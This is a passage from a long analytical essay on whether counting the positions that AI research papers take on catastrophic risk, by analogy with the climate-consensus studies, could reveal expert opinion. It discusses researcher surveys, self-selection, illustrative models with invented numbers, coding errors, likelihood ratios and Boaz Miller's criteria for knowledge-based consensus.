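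Field's small survey falls between the two methods, because Field raised the subject with respondents but asked for their attitudes instead of probabilities. Field also tested what they knew. Only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources and power. This is one of the main arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous. Some authors may therefore take no position because they have never come across the case for worrying.

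Here are the four surveys side by side:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this question | About 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 analysed | 10% | The same | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Karanam | 3,718 answers | Not given | What worries them most about AI | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
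| Field | 111 | About a tenth | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

Some other surveys are less useful here. Saeri and colleagues required their experts to have experience of research or governance related to AI risk, and accepted people who nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey. Their panel is sensible for ranking risks, but most researchers whose papers take no position would not have qualified for it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests considerable unease, but it doesn't show how many of them expect a catastrophe, because people can also want a slower pace out of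 concern about unemployment or misinformation.

### What the surveys reveal about silent papers

None of these surveys linked respondents' answers to the positions their own papers take, but we can still infer that many worried researchers write papers that aren't about safety. AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023, when about 1.5% of papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences were about safety. If the same percentage of the 19,874 people invited were safety researchers, there were about 300. About 760 respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Even if all 300 safety researchers had replied and given such an answer, most of the 760 would have published on something else.

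This is a rough estimate, because the share of papers is not the same as the share of authors and the survey also covered three other venues. Some authors outside safety may have mentioned catastrophe in a paper. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were fairly far off, because the estimate already assumes that every safety researcher replied. A paper that doesn't mention catastrophe is therefore poor evidence that its author thinks the risk is negligible.

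Taking no position is also poor evidence of agreement. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and nearly half of the respondents in 2024 gave answers below 10%. Of the three readings, irrelevance fits the results best, because most authors write about something else and have no occasion in their papers to express their opinions, which differ widely.

Asking authors to rate their own papers might not work as well as it did for climate research, where the full text often contained a position that the abstract omitted. A computer scientist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% would probably still say that their paper on image recognition takes no position. The endorsement rate would still exclude the paper, and researchers would have to ask for the author's opinion separately.

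## Who writes the papers that take a position

Most AI researchers never mention catastrophe in their papers, and their private opinions about it vary widely. People who fear a catastrophe have much more reason to write about it than people who don't. Because of this self-selection, the papers that take a position do not represent the wider field, and their endorsement rate could be very high even if most AI researchers doubted the risk.

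### From worrying to publishing

Someone who believes that AI could kill millions of people has an obvious reason to work on preventing it. They may seek training and a grant, join a group of like-minded researchers, and publish on the subject for years. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will usually work on something else, such as computer vision, because writing a rebuttal would take months and probably do little for their career. Both choices are reasonable, but only the worried researcher produces papers that a coder can count as taking a position on catastrophic risk.

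Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how people become safety researchers in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They imagine a computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about the future of AI and decides to make a career of reducing its risks. They say many people have followed a very similar path. In their view, several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from longtermism, existential risk studies, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The community sustains itself through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Because the study is an ethnography, it can show that this path exists but not what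 share of safety authors took it.

Money often comes from people with the same worries. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports that a small circle of donors close to effective altruism pays for much of the training of alignment researchers, including MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. The best-known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until recently), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. These donors dominate partly because effective altruists took up the subject early, while American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research.

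The subject's poor reputation probably strengthened self-selection. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Mildly curious students had good reason to stay away, so those who entered were presumably more convinced than average.

Some papers are written openly for readers who already share the concern. *ARCHES* says in its preface that its main goal is to show how researchers "already concerned about existential safety" might begin technical work on it, not to argue that an existential catastrophe is likely. That is a legitimate purpose for a research agenda, but a coder could still count the paper as endorsing a claim it doesn't test.

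*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) warns of possible bias in research on scheming, which it compares with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that most papers reporting scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community, who may be inclined to read too much into their results. It doesn't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. Overlapping authorship would also distort a count of papers' positions, even if every result were correct. If the same five people write 20 papers that endorse the risk, coders will count five people's opinions as 20 endorsements.

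*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed's study in a similar warning about intellectual monoculture, and proposes that researchers share their materials so outsiders can check their claims. Sharing materials might improve the papers, but it wouldn't change who has a motive to write them.

### Organisations and funders behind safety papers

The 2026 census of three machine-learning conferences allows a rough check on this account. Its researchers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model verify each match. About 600 papers, roughly a quarter, had a verified link to at least one of them. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. So Open Philanthropy dominates philanthropic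 funding for the safety papers, although about 95% of them don't credit it.

The share of papers with any link has also fallen, from five out of nine in 2019 to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers whose text the researchers could retrieve). People outside these organisations wrote about 85% of the additional papers. The researchers call their figures a lower bound and estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but including those would hardly change the result. Nine papers are too few for the 2019 percentage to mean much. The list also includes Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose staff may study safety for commercial reasons.

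An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), also found a varied field. It covered 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, and the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that treating safety as a synonym for existential risk excludes people who want AI systems to be safe but don't accept predictions of existential catastrophe. Their search was bound to find many such people because it included every word beginning with "robust", but it is still wrong to assume that all safety researchers fear extinction.

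This is good evidence against strong self-selection in safety research as a whole, but the endorsement rate includes only papers that take a position. A newcomer's paper on making a classifier less sensitive to noise probably won't mention catastrophe. If, hypothetically, 60 of the 150 linked papers from 2026 took a position and 40 of the other 804 did, linked papers would be 16% of safety papers but 60% of those in the endorsement rate. Nobody seems to have measured the real proportions, so the rapid growth from outside may have done little to diversify the papers that take a position.

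A grant from a donor who worries about catastrophic risk doesn't show that the researcher shares the worry. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on language processing, joked in a 2024 paper that the attractions of one kind of interpretability research included free pizza and funders in need of grant recipients. Some researchers may choose a topic because it is funded, and may open their papers with a sentence about catastrophe because the donor expects one.

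### Who works with whom

Safety and ethics researchers often disagree about how much attention catastrophic risk deserves. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied how often the two groups work together, using 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model. They scored each paper by the proportion of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and each author by combining the scores of their papers.

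In the network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Of the collaborations that included a safety researcher, 73.5% were between safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages imply that safety researchers make up about 55% of participants, counting each person once per collaboration. If people chose co-authors regardless of field, about half of collaborations would stay within one field (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.5), so the two fields look strongly separated.

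The method exaggerates how much researchers co-author within their own field, though. If two people have each written two papers, one of them together, they share half of the evidence that determines their labels. Co-authors will therefore tend to get the same label even if nobody prefers to work within their own field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this similarity, so the comparison doesn't correct for it.

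It is also unclear how Roytburg and Miller treated the 51% of authors in the network who had used both kinds of keyword. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every collaborator counts as either safety or ethics, so the researchers must have left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice hides some of the contact between the fields.

Their other measures suggest a smaller gap. Of all pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure with random labels is 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from how co-authorship in these conferences works.

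The separation is probably real but smaller than the headline figure. Because of it, a study's choice of venues can largely determine which side of the argument it finds. The network leaves out everyone who publishes on neither safety nor ethics, so it can't show how separate worried researchers are from the rest of machine learning.

### Where critics publish

Critics of catastrophic-risk claims often choose not to write papers at all. Swoboda and colleagues noticed that worried scholars publish academic work as well as giving interviews, whereas their opponents mostly use opinion pieces, blogs and social media. They found "hardly any scholarly publications" that set out the opposing view rigorously, and named a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. The philosopher David Thorstad has a paper on the limits to AI growth among the 81 that Bareis and colleagues reviewed,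 but he made his argument about distraction from present harms in a blog post, so a count of papers would leave it out.

Yampolskiy likewise found objections to AI risk in comments by a web developer, a psychologist and the publisher of a magazine for sceptics. Critics inside the field also express their views outside research papers. In 2009 a panel set up by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, considered whether people might lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel was sceptical, but a search for research papers could easily miss its conclusions.

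Surveys can miss the same people. AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who fear an existential catastrophe. The survey's results therefore don't include his objection. This one case doesn't show how common such refusals are.

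Critics may also find it hard to publish in technical venues. Machine-learning conferences mostly want new methods and experiments, and it isn't obvious what experiment would show that AI will never cause a catastrophe. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists also seem to constrain what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes this argument from their introduction to a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Their claim is hard to check because that would require knowing which papers reviewers rejected and which were never written. Critics can publish elsewhere, as they did in the special issue and at the ethics conferences, whose researchers wrote most of the confrontational papers described earlier.

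Researchers worried about catastrophic risk have their own reasons not to publish. Krueger listed the explanations he had heard from researchers outside universities: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Managers at AI companies may also object. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

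### A simple model of selection

Suppose a field contains 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 believe that AI poses a catastrophic risk and 900 doubt it. If half of the believers but only 1% of the doubters publish a paper that takes a position, there will be 50 endorsing papers and nine rejecting ones. The endorsement rate among these papers will be 85%, although 90% of the researchers are doubters.

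More generally, let π be the share of researchers who hold the view, a the average number of position-taking papers per believer, and b the average number per doubter. Then

observed rate = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Only the ratio a/b affects the result. In the example it is 50. The table gives the observed rate for several illustrative ratios:

| Who publishes more | 10% hold the view | 50% hold the view | 90% hold the view |
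|---|---|---|---|
| Believers, 50 times as much | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Believers, 5 times as much | 36% | 83% | 98% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Doubters, 5 times as much | 2% | 17% | 64% |

With a ratio of 50, a field of doubters and a field of believers both seem to agree with the claim. Coding errors could easily hide the gap between 98% and 99.8%. Collecting more papers wouldn't help, because they would come from the same unrepresentative authors.

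The bottom row could describe a corpus of mostly ethics papers. Researchers who think talk of extinction is a distraction have a reason to say so in these papers, while colleagues who accept the risk may have no reason to mention it. A large majority of the papers that take a position would then reject the claim, even if the researchers were evenly divided.

The formula can also estimate the share of researchers who hold a view from the share of papers that endorse it, but only if the reader knows how much more often believers publish than doubters. Suppose a study of AI papers found an endorsement rate of 97%, as the climate study did. If believers and doubters published equally often, 97% of researchers would hold the view. If believers published five times as much as doubters, the true share would be 87%, and if they published 50 times as much, it would be 39%.

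The model simplifies by dividing researchers into two camps, leaving out uncertain papers and assuming that every paper reflects its author's real opinion. The ratio depends on the statement coders use and the venues they include. For instance, adding ethics conferences would raise b.

### Did they choose the subject because of the view?

Specialists in every field select themselves. People who think vaccines are useless rarely become immunologists, but most of us still trust immunologists about vaccines. Self-selection makes a count of papers unrepresentative, but it doesn't mean the specialists are wrong. They may hold their view because they have studied the evidence, in which case their opinion should count for more than that of a colleague who hasn't.

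Field's findings fit this reply. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for other academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to agree with the statement. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

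The evidence is weak, however. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme that funded the survey, and all their reported averages are consistent with a sample of just seven people. The correlation with knowledge of instrumental convergence was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

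Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. This is slight evidence against the idea that exposure to the arguments produces worry. But at most 87 people finished this part, and reading for five minutes is very different from studying the arguments for years.

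Learning and self-selection can be hard to separate. According to Transformer, many prominent safety researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with their decision to join the field. Reading his arguments convinced them before they did any research of their own. Others presumably read the same arguments, found them weak and stayed away. People who change their minds later may also leave the field and write about something else. Counting the researchers who remain therefore can't show whether the arguments were good.

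### Who counts as an expert

One response would be to count only experts' papers, but people disagree about who the experts are. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts on AI risk because they specialise in areas such as computer vision. He compares them to someone who knows everything about cement but not where to put a building's emergency exits. His catalogue also includes the opposite complaint, made by some sceptics, that safety researchers don't write code.

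Field's results give each side some support. Among academics, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (Field describes a fifth of respondents as having heard of it, but they knew it at least fairly well.) The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. But 44% of academics had at most heard of Markov random fields, an established machine-learning tool, so not knowing one specialised concept well isn't a very good reason to dismiss someone's opinion.

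Yampolskiy quotes a definition of AI risk sceptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". If people usually join that community because they accept the risk, its consensus partly reflects who joined. Counting only machine-learning researchers avoids this problem but includes many people who have never considered the question.

Both groups also have interests in the outcome. Yampolskiy points out that AI developers' careers and stock options depend on AI development continuing unobstructed. Safety researchers depend on donors who take catastrophe seriously, and Silva lists overlapping funding networks among the things that hold their community together. These interests are a reason to check each side's arguments carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

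Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Under that definition, ethics researchers, such as those who study biased hiring software, count as safety experts. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field. A narrower definition based on catastrophic risk would exclude many of the critics and so increase the apparent agreement among experts.

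Climate science has less of this problem. Someone can study clouds, ocean currents or ice cores without a prior opinion on what is causing the present warming, and their measurements may change their mind. People who doubted a human cause could still have worked in the field. Some self-selection remains, since a person who thought warming was a hoax would be unlikely to study ways of preventing it, but the evidence for the cause doesn't come only from such studies.

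Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible has much less reason to research how to prevent one. Interpretability is closer to the climate case, because understanding how a model works is useful whether or not AI is dangerous. An interpretability researcher who began with no opinion and took a position because of experimental results would be better evidence than one who entered the field already worried. A coder who read only their abstracts couldn't tell the two apart.

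## What the full exercise would return, and how much it would show

Nobody has coded a large collection of AI papers against a single statement about catastrophe, but we can roughly predict the result. Suppose researchers coded the abstracts of 10,000 recent conference papers against the worth-working-on statement, that an AI catastrophe is probable enough to deserve work on preventing it. They would probably report a very high endorsement rate, based on fewer than a hundred papers.

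### Ten thousand hypothetical papers

Only one number in the calculation comes from a real count. Silva classified 1,282 of the 20,160 papers that ten venues accepted in 2025 as safety research, or 6.4%. The other inputs are guesses:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 640 of 10,000 | Measured share for 2025 |
| Safety papers that endorse the statement | 64 (10%) | Assumed |
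| Safety papers that reject it | 0 | Assumed |
| Other papers that endorse it | 9 of 9,360 | Assumed |
| Other papers that reject it | 5 of 9,360 | Assumed |
| Papers that leave the question open | 0 | Assumed |
| Coding errors | 0 | Assumed |

Altogether 73 papers endorse the statement and five reject it, so the endorsement rate is

73 / (73 + 5) = 94%

The other 9,922 papers, or 99.2%, are silent.

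The 10% estimate has the weakest support. About 9% of Silva's safety papers are on topics that fear of a catastrophe often motivates, such as deception and the control of AI systems. But many of those abstracts may never mention the danger, and some abstracts on other topics may mention it. The estimate of five rejections has slightly more support. If the mix of venues matched Silva's for 2025, about 230 of the 10,000 papers would come from ethics conferences. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, 26 of the 1,775 ethics papers were confrontational, and the same proportion of the 230 would be three or four papers. One or two more might come from other venues.

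### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of this table changes a single input and leaves the others alone:

| Change | Endorse | Reject or uncertain | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 5 | 94% |
| 20% of safety papers endorse, instead of 10% | 137 | 5 | 96% |
| 5% of safety papers endorse | 41 | 5 | 89% |
| Eight more papers leave the question open | 73 | 13 | 85% |
| Safety's share is 0.5%, as in 2020 | 14 | 5 | 74% |
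| Ethics venues add 30 papers that reject | 73 | 35 | 68% |
| Coders use a stronger statement | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Coders misread 1% of silent papers, always as endorsing | 172 | 5 | 97% |
| The same errors, split evenly | 122 | 55 | 69% |
| The same errors, always as rejecting | 73 | 104 | 41% |

Doubling the number of worried safety papers would raise the share that endorse the risk by less than three percentage points, because endorsing papers already outnumber rejecting ones by about 15 to one. Adding a few dozen rejecting papers would change the share far more. If the 10,000 papers were a random sample from a much larger literature, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 86% to 97%.

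Thirty papers from ethics venues is a generous assumption. At the frequency Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, researchers would have to add about 2,000 ethics papers to find 30, and the three ethics venues in Silva's corpus published only 1,708 in six years. But someone who wanted to give critics a fair hearing might well add several years of those conferences. The rate would then fall by 26 points because of the choice of venues.

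The row for 2020 shows that the rate could rise even if no author changed their mind. If researchers repeated the exercise every year, it would climb from 74% in 2020 to 94% in 2025 just because safety papers became more common. Tol raised this problem with the climate study in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*. Cook and colleagues had reported a slight rise in endorsement over time. Tol attributed it to a growing share of papers on the impacts of warming and ways to limit it. He found no statistically significant rise within that group or within the papers on methods and past climates.

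The stronger statement in the table is that a catastrophe is likely without new safeguards. An author who thinks the risk is too small to deserve any work would hardly call a catastrophe likely, so the five papers that reject the weaker statement probably reject this one too. The figure of eight endorsements is a guess and may be too high. Of the 3,896 climate abstracts that endorsed human-caused warming, only 64 stated that humans were the main cause. If the same proportion of AI abstracts that endorse the weaker statement also endorsed the stronger one, there would be about one endorsement.

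### Coding errors when almost everything is silent

In the last three rows, the coders are right about 99% of the 9,922 silent papers. They misclassify the other 1%, or 99 papers, which is more than the 78 that take a position. Most of the papers behind the endorsement rate would therefore be mistakes, and the rate could be anything from 41% to 97%, depending on how many of the mistakes were coded as endorsements.

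Such errors would have affected the climate study much less because a third of its abstracts took a position. If coders had misread 1% of the 7,930 abstracts that took no position as rejections, they would have added 79 rejections, and the endorsement rate would have fallen only from 97% to 95%.

An error rate of 1% isn't pessimistic, since the two language models that Silva compared disagreed on 2% of papers when deciding only whether to keep them as safety or ethics research. To keep false cases below a tenth of the total, coders would have to misread fewer than one silent paper in 1,100.

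Even in the climate study, errors proportionally affected the rarest category most. *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings before and after raters resolved their disagreements. Endorsements fell by 281 (6.7%) and rejections by 32 (29%), so the consensus rose from 96.6% to 97.1%. With only five rejections, as in the AI example, a similar correction could easily remove one or two.

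Tol's criticism would also be much more serious for AI. He estimated that 6.7% of the final climate ratings were wrong and, by the team's account, in effect treated 55% of the abstracts wrongly rated as silent as rejections. Applied to the 9,922 silent AI papers, the same assumptions would add about 299 endorsements and 366 rejections, lowering the endorsement rate from 94% to 50%. The climate team could answer Tol because it had records of how raters changed their minds. Researchers coding AI papers would need similar records, since nobody knows whether their errors would favor endorsement or rejection.

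Two people could reread all 177 papers flagged as taking a position in a few days and discard the false ones. Silva's two-stage method uses a similar check, in which the second model confirmed only 2,182 of the 3,172 papers that the first had kept as safety research. But rereading the flagged papers wouldn't catch those that coders wrongly marked as silent. If coders missed two of the five rejections, perhaps because critics expressed themselves indirectly, the rate would rise to 96% without anyone noticing the error.

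### The authors behind the silent papers

Suppose the coding is perfect, each paper has one author, and the 78 authors who take a position mean what they write. How many of the 10,000 authors agree with the statement?

If we assume nothing about the silent authors, they might all disagree. Only the 73 who endorsed the statement would then agree with it, or 0.7%. They might instead all agree, in which case everyone would accept the statement except the five who rejected it, or 99.95%. In general, if N is the number of papers, E the number that endorse and S the number that are silent, the true share lies somewhere between

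E / N and (E + S) / N

The distance between the bounds is S / N, the share of silent papers. The same calculation works for climate, using the study's abstracts or the smaller set of papers that authors rated themselves:

| Papers | Lower bound | Upper bound | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical AI papers | 0.7% | 99.95% | 99.2 points |
| Climate abstracts, as volunteers rated them | 32.6% | 99.0% | 66.4 points |
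| Climate papers, as their authors rated them | 62.7% | 98.2% | 35.5 points |

The AI count is compatible with almost any level of concern in the field, from nearly everyone being worried to nearly nobody, even though its 94% endorsement rate is close to the climate figure.

In the climate debate, people have treated each end of the range as the answer. James Powell put the consensus at 99.99%. *Does It Matter if the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming Is 97% or 99.99%?* (Skuce, Cook and colleagues, 2016) objects that this figure depends on assuming that abstracts without a stated position endorse the consensus. Tol at one point counted such abstracts as not endorsing it. *Consensus on consensus* (2016) replies that by Tol's standard there would be no consensus on plate tectonics either, presumably because geologists seldom bother to affirm it. With the same data from the AI example,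 Powell's assumption would give 99.95% and Tol's 0.7%.

Two kinds of extra evidence narrow the range for climate. If the 14% of authors who replied are typical of the rest, their ratings of their own papers cut the range roughly in half, as the table shows. On the same assumption, Cook and colleagues estimated that about 7,600 of the 11,944 papers took a position somewhere in their full text, and that 96.7% of these endorsed human-caused warming.

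The other evidence comes mainly from surveys of scientists. *Consensus on consensus* brings together six independent studies that put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90% to 100%. One of the six, Oreskes's count of abstracts, has the same problem with papers that state no position. The surveys recorded scientists' views directly, so they don't depend on how anyone interprets such papers, and they suggest that the true figure is near the top of the range.

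In the latest survey of AI researchers described earlier, about half of the respondents put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Someone who had read only the abstracts would have no reason to estimate that share at 50% rather than 5% or 95%.

### What a high rate would be evidence of

Most readers of such a study would care more about whether AI is dangerous than about what researchers think. How strongly a 94% endorsement rate is evidence of danger depends on how likely the same rate would be if AI were not dangerous.

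Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

A ratio of 1 means that the result should change nobody's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that a study has a 95% chance of finding an endorsement rate above 90% if the warnings about AI are well founded. If they are unfounded, the chance might still be 90%, because worried researchers would write nearly all the papers that take a position in either case. The ratio is then

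0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06

and somebody who began with a 50% belief in the warnings should raise it to 51%.

In a field where people chose their subjects for unrelated reasons, the chances might be 90% and 15%. The ratio would then be 6, and the same person should move from 50% to 86%, even though both studies would have reported the same percentage. All these probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks self-selection in AI safety is weaker than these numbers assume would get a ratio between the two.

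With the first set of numbers, a rate below 90% would be more informative than one above it. The chance of a rate that low is 5% if the warnings are sound and 10% if they aren't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and a 50% belief that the warnings are sound should fall to 33%. This would apply only if researchers had chosen the corpus before seeing the results, because anyone can get a low rate by adding enough papers from ethics conferences.

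Tol thought self-selection had probably inflated the climate figure of 97% too. He said that authors usually go along with the consensus on matters outside their main topic, and that a paper on climate impacts would be harder to publish if it denied that humans were changing the climate. To support this, he split the sample by topic. Among papers that took a position, 99.4% of those on impacts and mitigation endorsed human-caused warming, compared with 92.8% of those on methods and past climates.

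This criticism is fair, but the climate result still holds, because more than 90% of the papers endorsed human-caused warming even in the group that self-selection should affect least.

A comparable split in the hypothetical AI corpus would separate safety papers from all the others. All 64 safety papers endorse the statement, as do nine of the 14 other papers (64%, with a margin of error from about 39% to 84%). Those 14 are the papers least affected by self-selection, but there are too few of them to support any conclusion. Most of the endorsements behind the 94% figure come from the safety papers, which self-selection affects most.

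### What the silence would be evidence of

A sceptic could ignore the endorsement rate and argue that the field must think the risk is unreal, because if AI might kill millions of people, surely more than 73 papers in 10,000 would mention it.

A field that thought the risk was imaginary would be almost silent about it. We would expect the same from a worried field whose members mostly write about subjects such as image recognition and faster training, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

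Take the nine endorsing papers from outside safety. If half of the authors were worried and mentioned it in one paper out of 500, the 9,360 papers would contain about nine endorsements:

9,360 × 0.5 × 0.002 ≈ 9

If only 5% were worried but they mentioned it in one paper out of 50, there would also be about nine:

9,360 × 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 9

A count of papers can't separate these possibilities without independent information on how often worried authors mention their worry.

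Researchers may not state a position in their papers even when most of them agree with it, as Cook and colleagues argued was the case in climate research, so silence is a poor sign of disbelief.

The argument from silence would be stronger for papers where the subject ought to come up. If a paper on AI-assisted virus design didn't mention catastrophe, that might suggest its authors thought the possibility remote. They could have other reasons for leaving it out, though, such as not wanting to advertise a dangerous use.

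### When agreement among experts counts

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a consensus is evidence for what the experts agree on when shared knowledge best explains their agreement. This means ruling out that the experts were lucky, share a bias that keeps misleading them, or are presenting a united front for some practical purpose. In 1956, for example, American geneticists published a joint report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared physicists would claim the subject for themselves.

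Independence is an obvious requirement. Miller discusses Alvin Goldman's test, under which a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This is the likelihood ratio applied to one person. A follower who repeats whatever a guru teaches would agree either way, so a thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. A follower who has critically examined the guru's reasons is partly independent, so their agreement adds some weight.

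Strict independence is too much to ask, however. Miller points out that scientists in large groups divide their work and rely on each other's results, which usually improves their conclusions. The safety researchers who took up the subject after reading the same few authors are therefore not necessarily like the guru's followers. Whether they are depends on whether they checked the arguments and would have dropped the subject if they had found the arguments weak.

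A large and varied consensus isn't necessarily sound either, because unrelated biases can all push in the same direction. For about thirty years, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In Miller's account, an influential paper had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies made money from antacids that patients took continually. To overturn the consensus, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics.

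Miller proposes that a consensus is likely to reflect knowledge when the experts share standards and basic concepts, varied lines of evidence appear to support the claim, and the experts are socially diverse. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the 73 endorsing papers might meet all three rather poorly.

**Shared standards.** Some apparent agreements depend on vague words. Miller's example is a 1994 United Nations conference on population, where delegates reportedly agreed on terms such as "women's empowerment" while leaving them open to interpretation. Papers on AI use "catastrophe" just as loosely, so some of the 73 authors might have extinction in mind and others a very costly accident. A strict codebook would help coders read the word consistently, but authors could still have meant different things by it. Safety researchers also have no agreed method for testing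 whether a catastrophe is likely.

Climate scientists can compare several kinds of evidence, including temperature records, the physics of greenhouse gases and the history of past climates. Silva found that 94% of AI safety papers use automated metrics, while about 1% report studies of people and 0.8% draw on deployed systems. These figures cover all safety papers, most of which may not take a position on catastrophic risk, and automated tests are often the right way to study a model. Still, the figures suggest that experimental evidence on AI risk comes mainly from automated tests. Theoretical arguments for expecting a catastrophe provide separate support, but many authors got them from the same writings.

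**Diverse experts.** Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study. It would seem convincing until somebody discovered that tobacco companies had funded all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because donors who worry about AI have no product to protect. But if most of the 73 papers came from researchers who shared a few donors and a set of prior beliefs, that would be a reason to give their agreement less weight. The same goes for any consensus among AI company employees that the risk is small.

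The five rejections wouldn't count against a consensus in Miller's sense. If 100 people each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there is a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it and a 99% chance that at least 90 do. A few dissenters are normal even on settled questions, such as whether HIV causes AIDS.

Miller also distinguishes accepting a claim from believing it. Researchers accept a claim when they take it for granted in their work, which they may do for convenience even if they have doubts. An abstract that opens with a warning about AI and then presents a new training method shows acceptance at most. Surveys ask about belief, but Miller doesn't think agreement among people surveyed at random is a sound basis for inferring knowledge either, because they may have understood the question differently and reached the same answer for unrelated reasons.

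A consensus that fails Miller's conditions may still be true, and the experts may have good reasons for it, but their agreement adds nothing to those reasons. Someone who wanted to know whether AI is dangerous would learn more by reading the 73 papers, and the five that disagree, than by counting them.

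## Study designs that would tell more

A count of abstracts can't show what authors who state no position think, or why the others hold the positions they state. Researchers have already tried parts of several designs that could show more.

### Asking authors about their papers and themselves

The simplest addition is to survey the AI authors whose papers the coders read. They could rate their own papers, as the climate authors did, and say whether they personally agree with the statement.

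Suppose 1,000 authors reply, one for each paper, with these invented results:

| Author's own view | Paper endorses | Paper is silent | Paper rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the statement | 20 | 380 | 0 | 400 |
| Disagrees | 0 | 598 | 2 | 600 |

Of the 22 papers that take a position, 20 endorse the statement, an endorsement rate of 91%, but only 40% of all the researchers agree with it. Among those whose papers take no position, 39% agree. The table also gives the strength of self-selection. Of the researchers who agree, 5% wrote a paper that takes a position, compared with 0.33% of those who disagree, so a/b in the earlier selection formula is 15.

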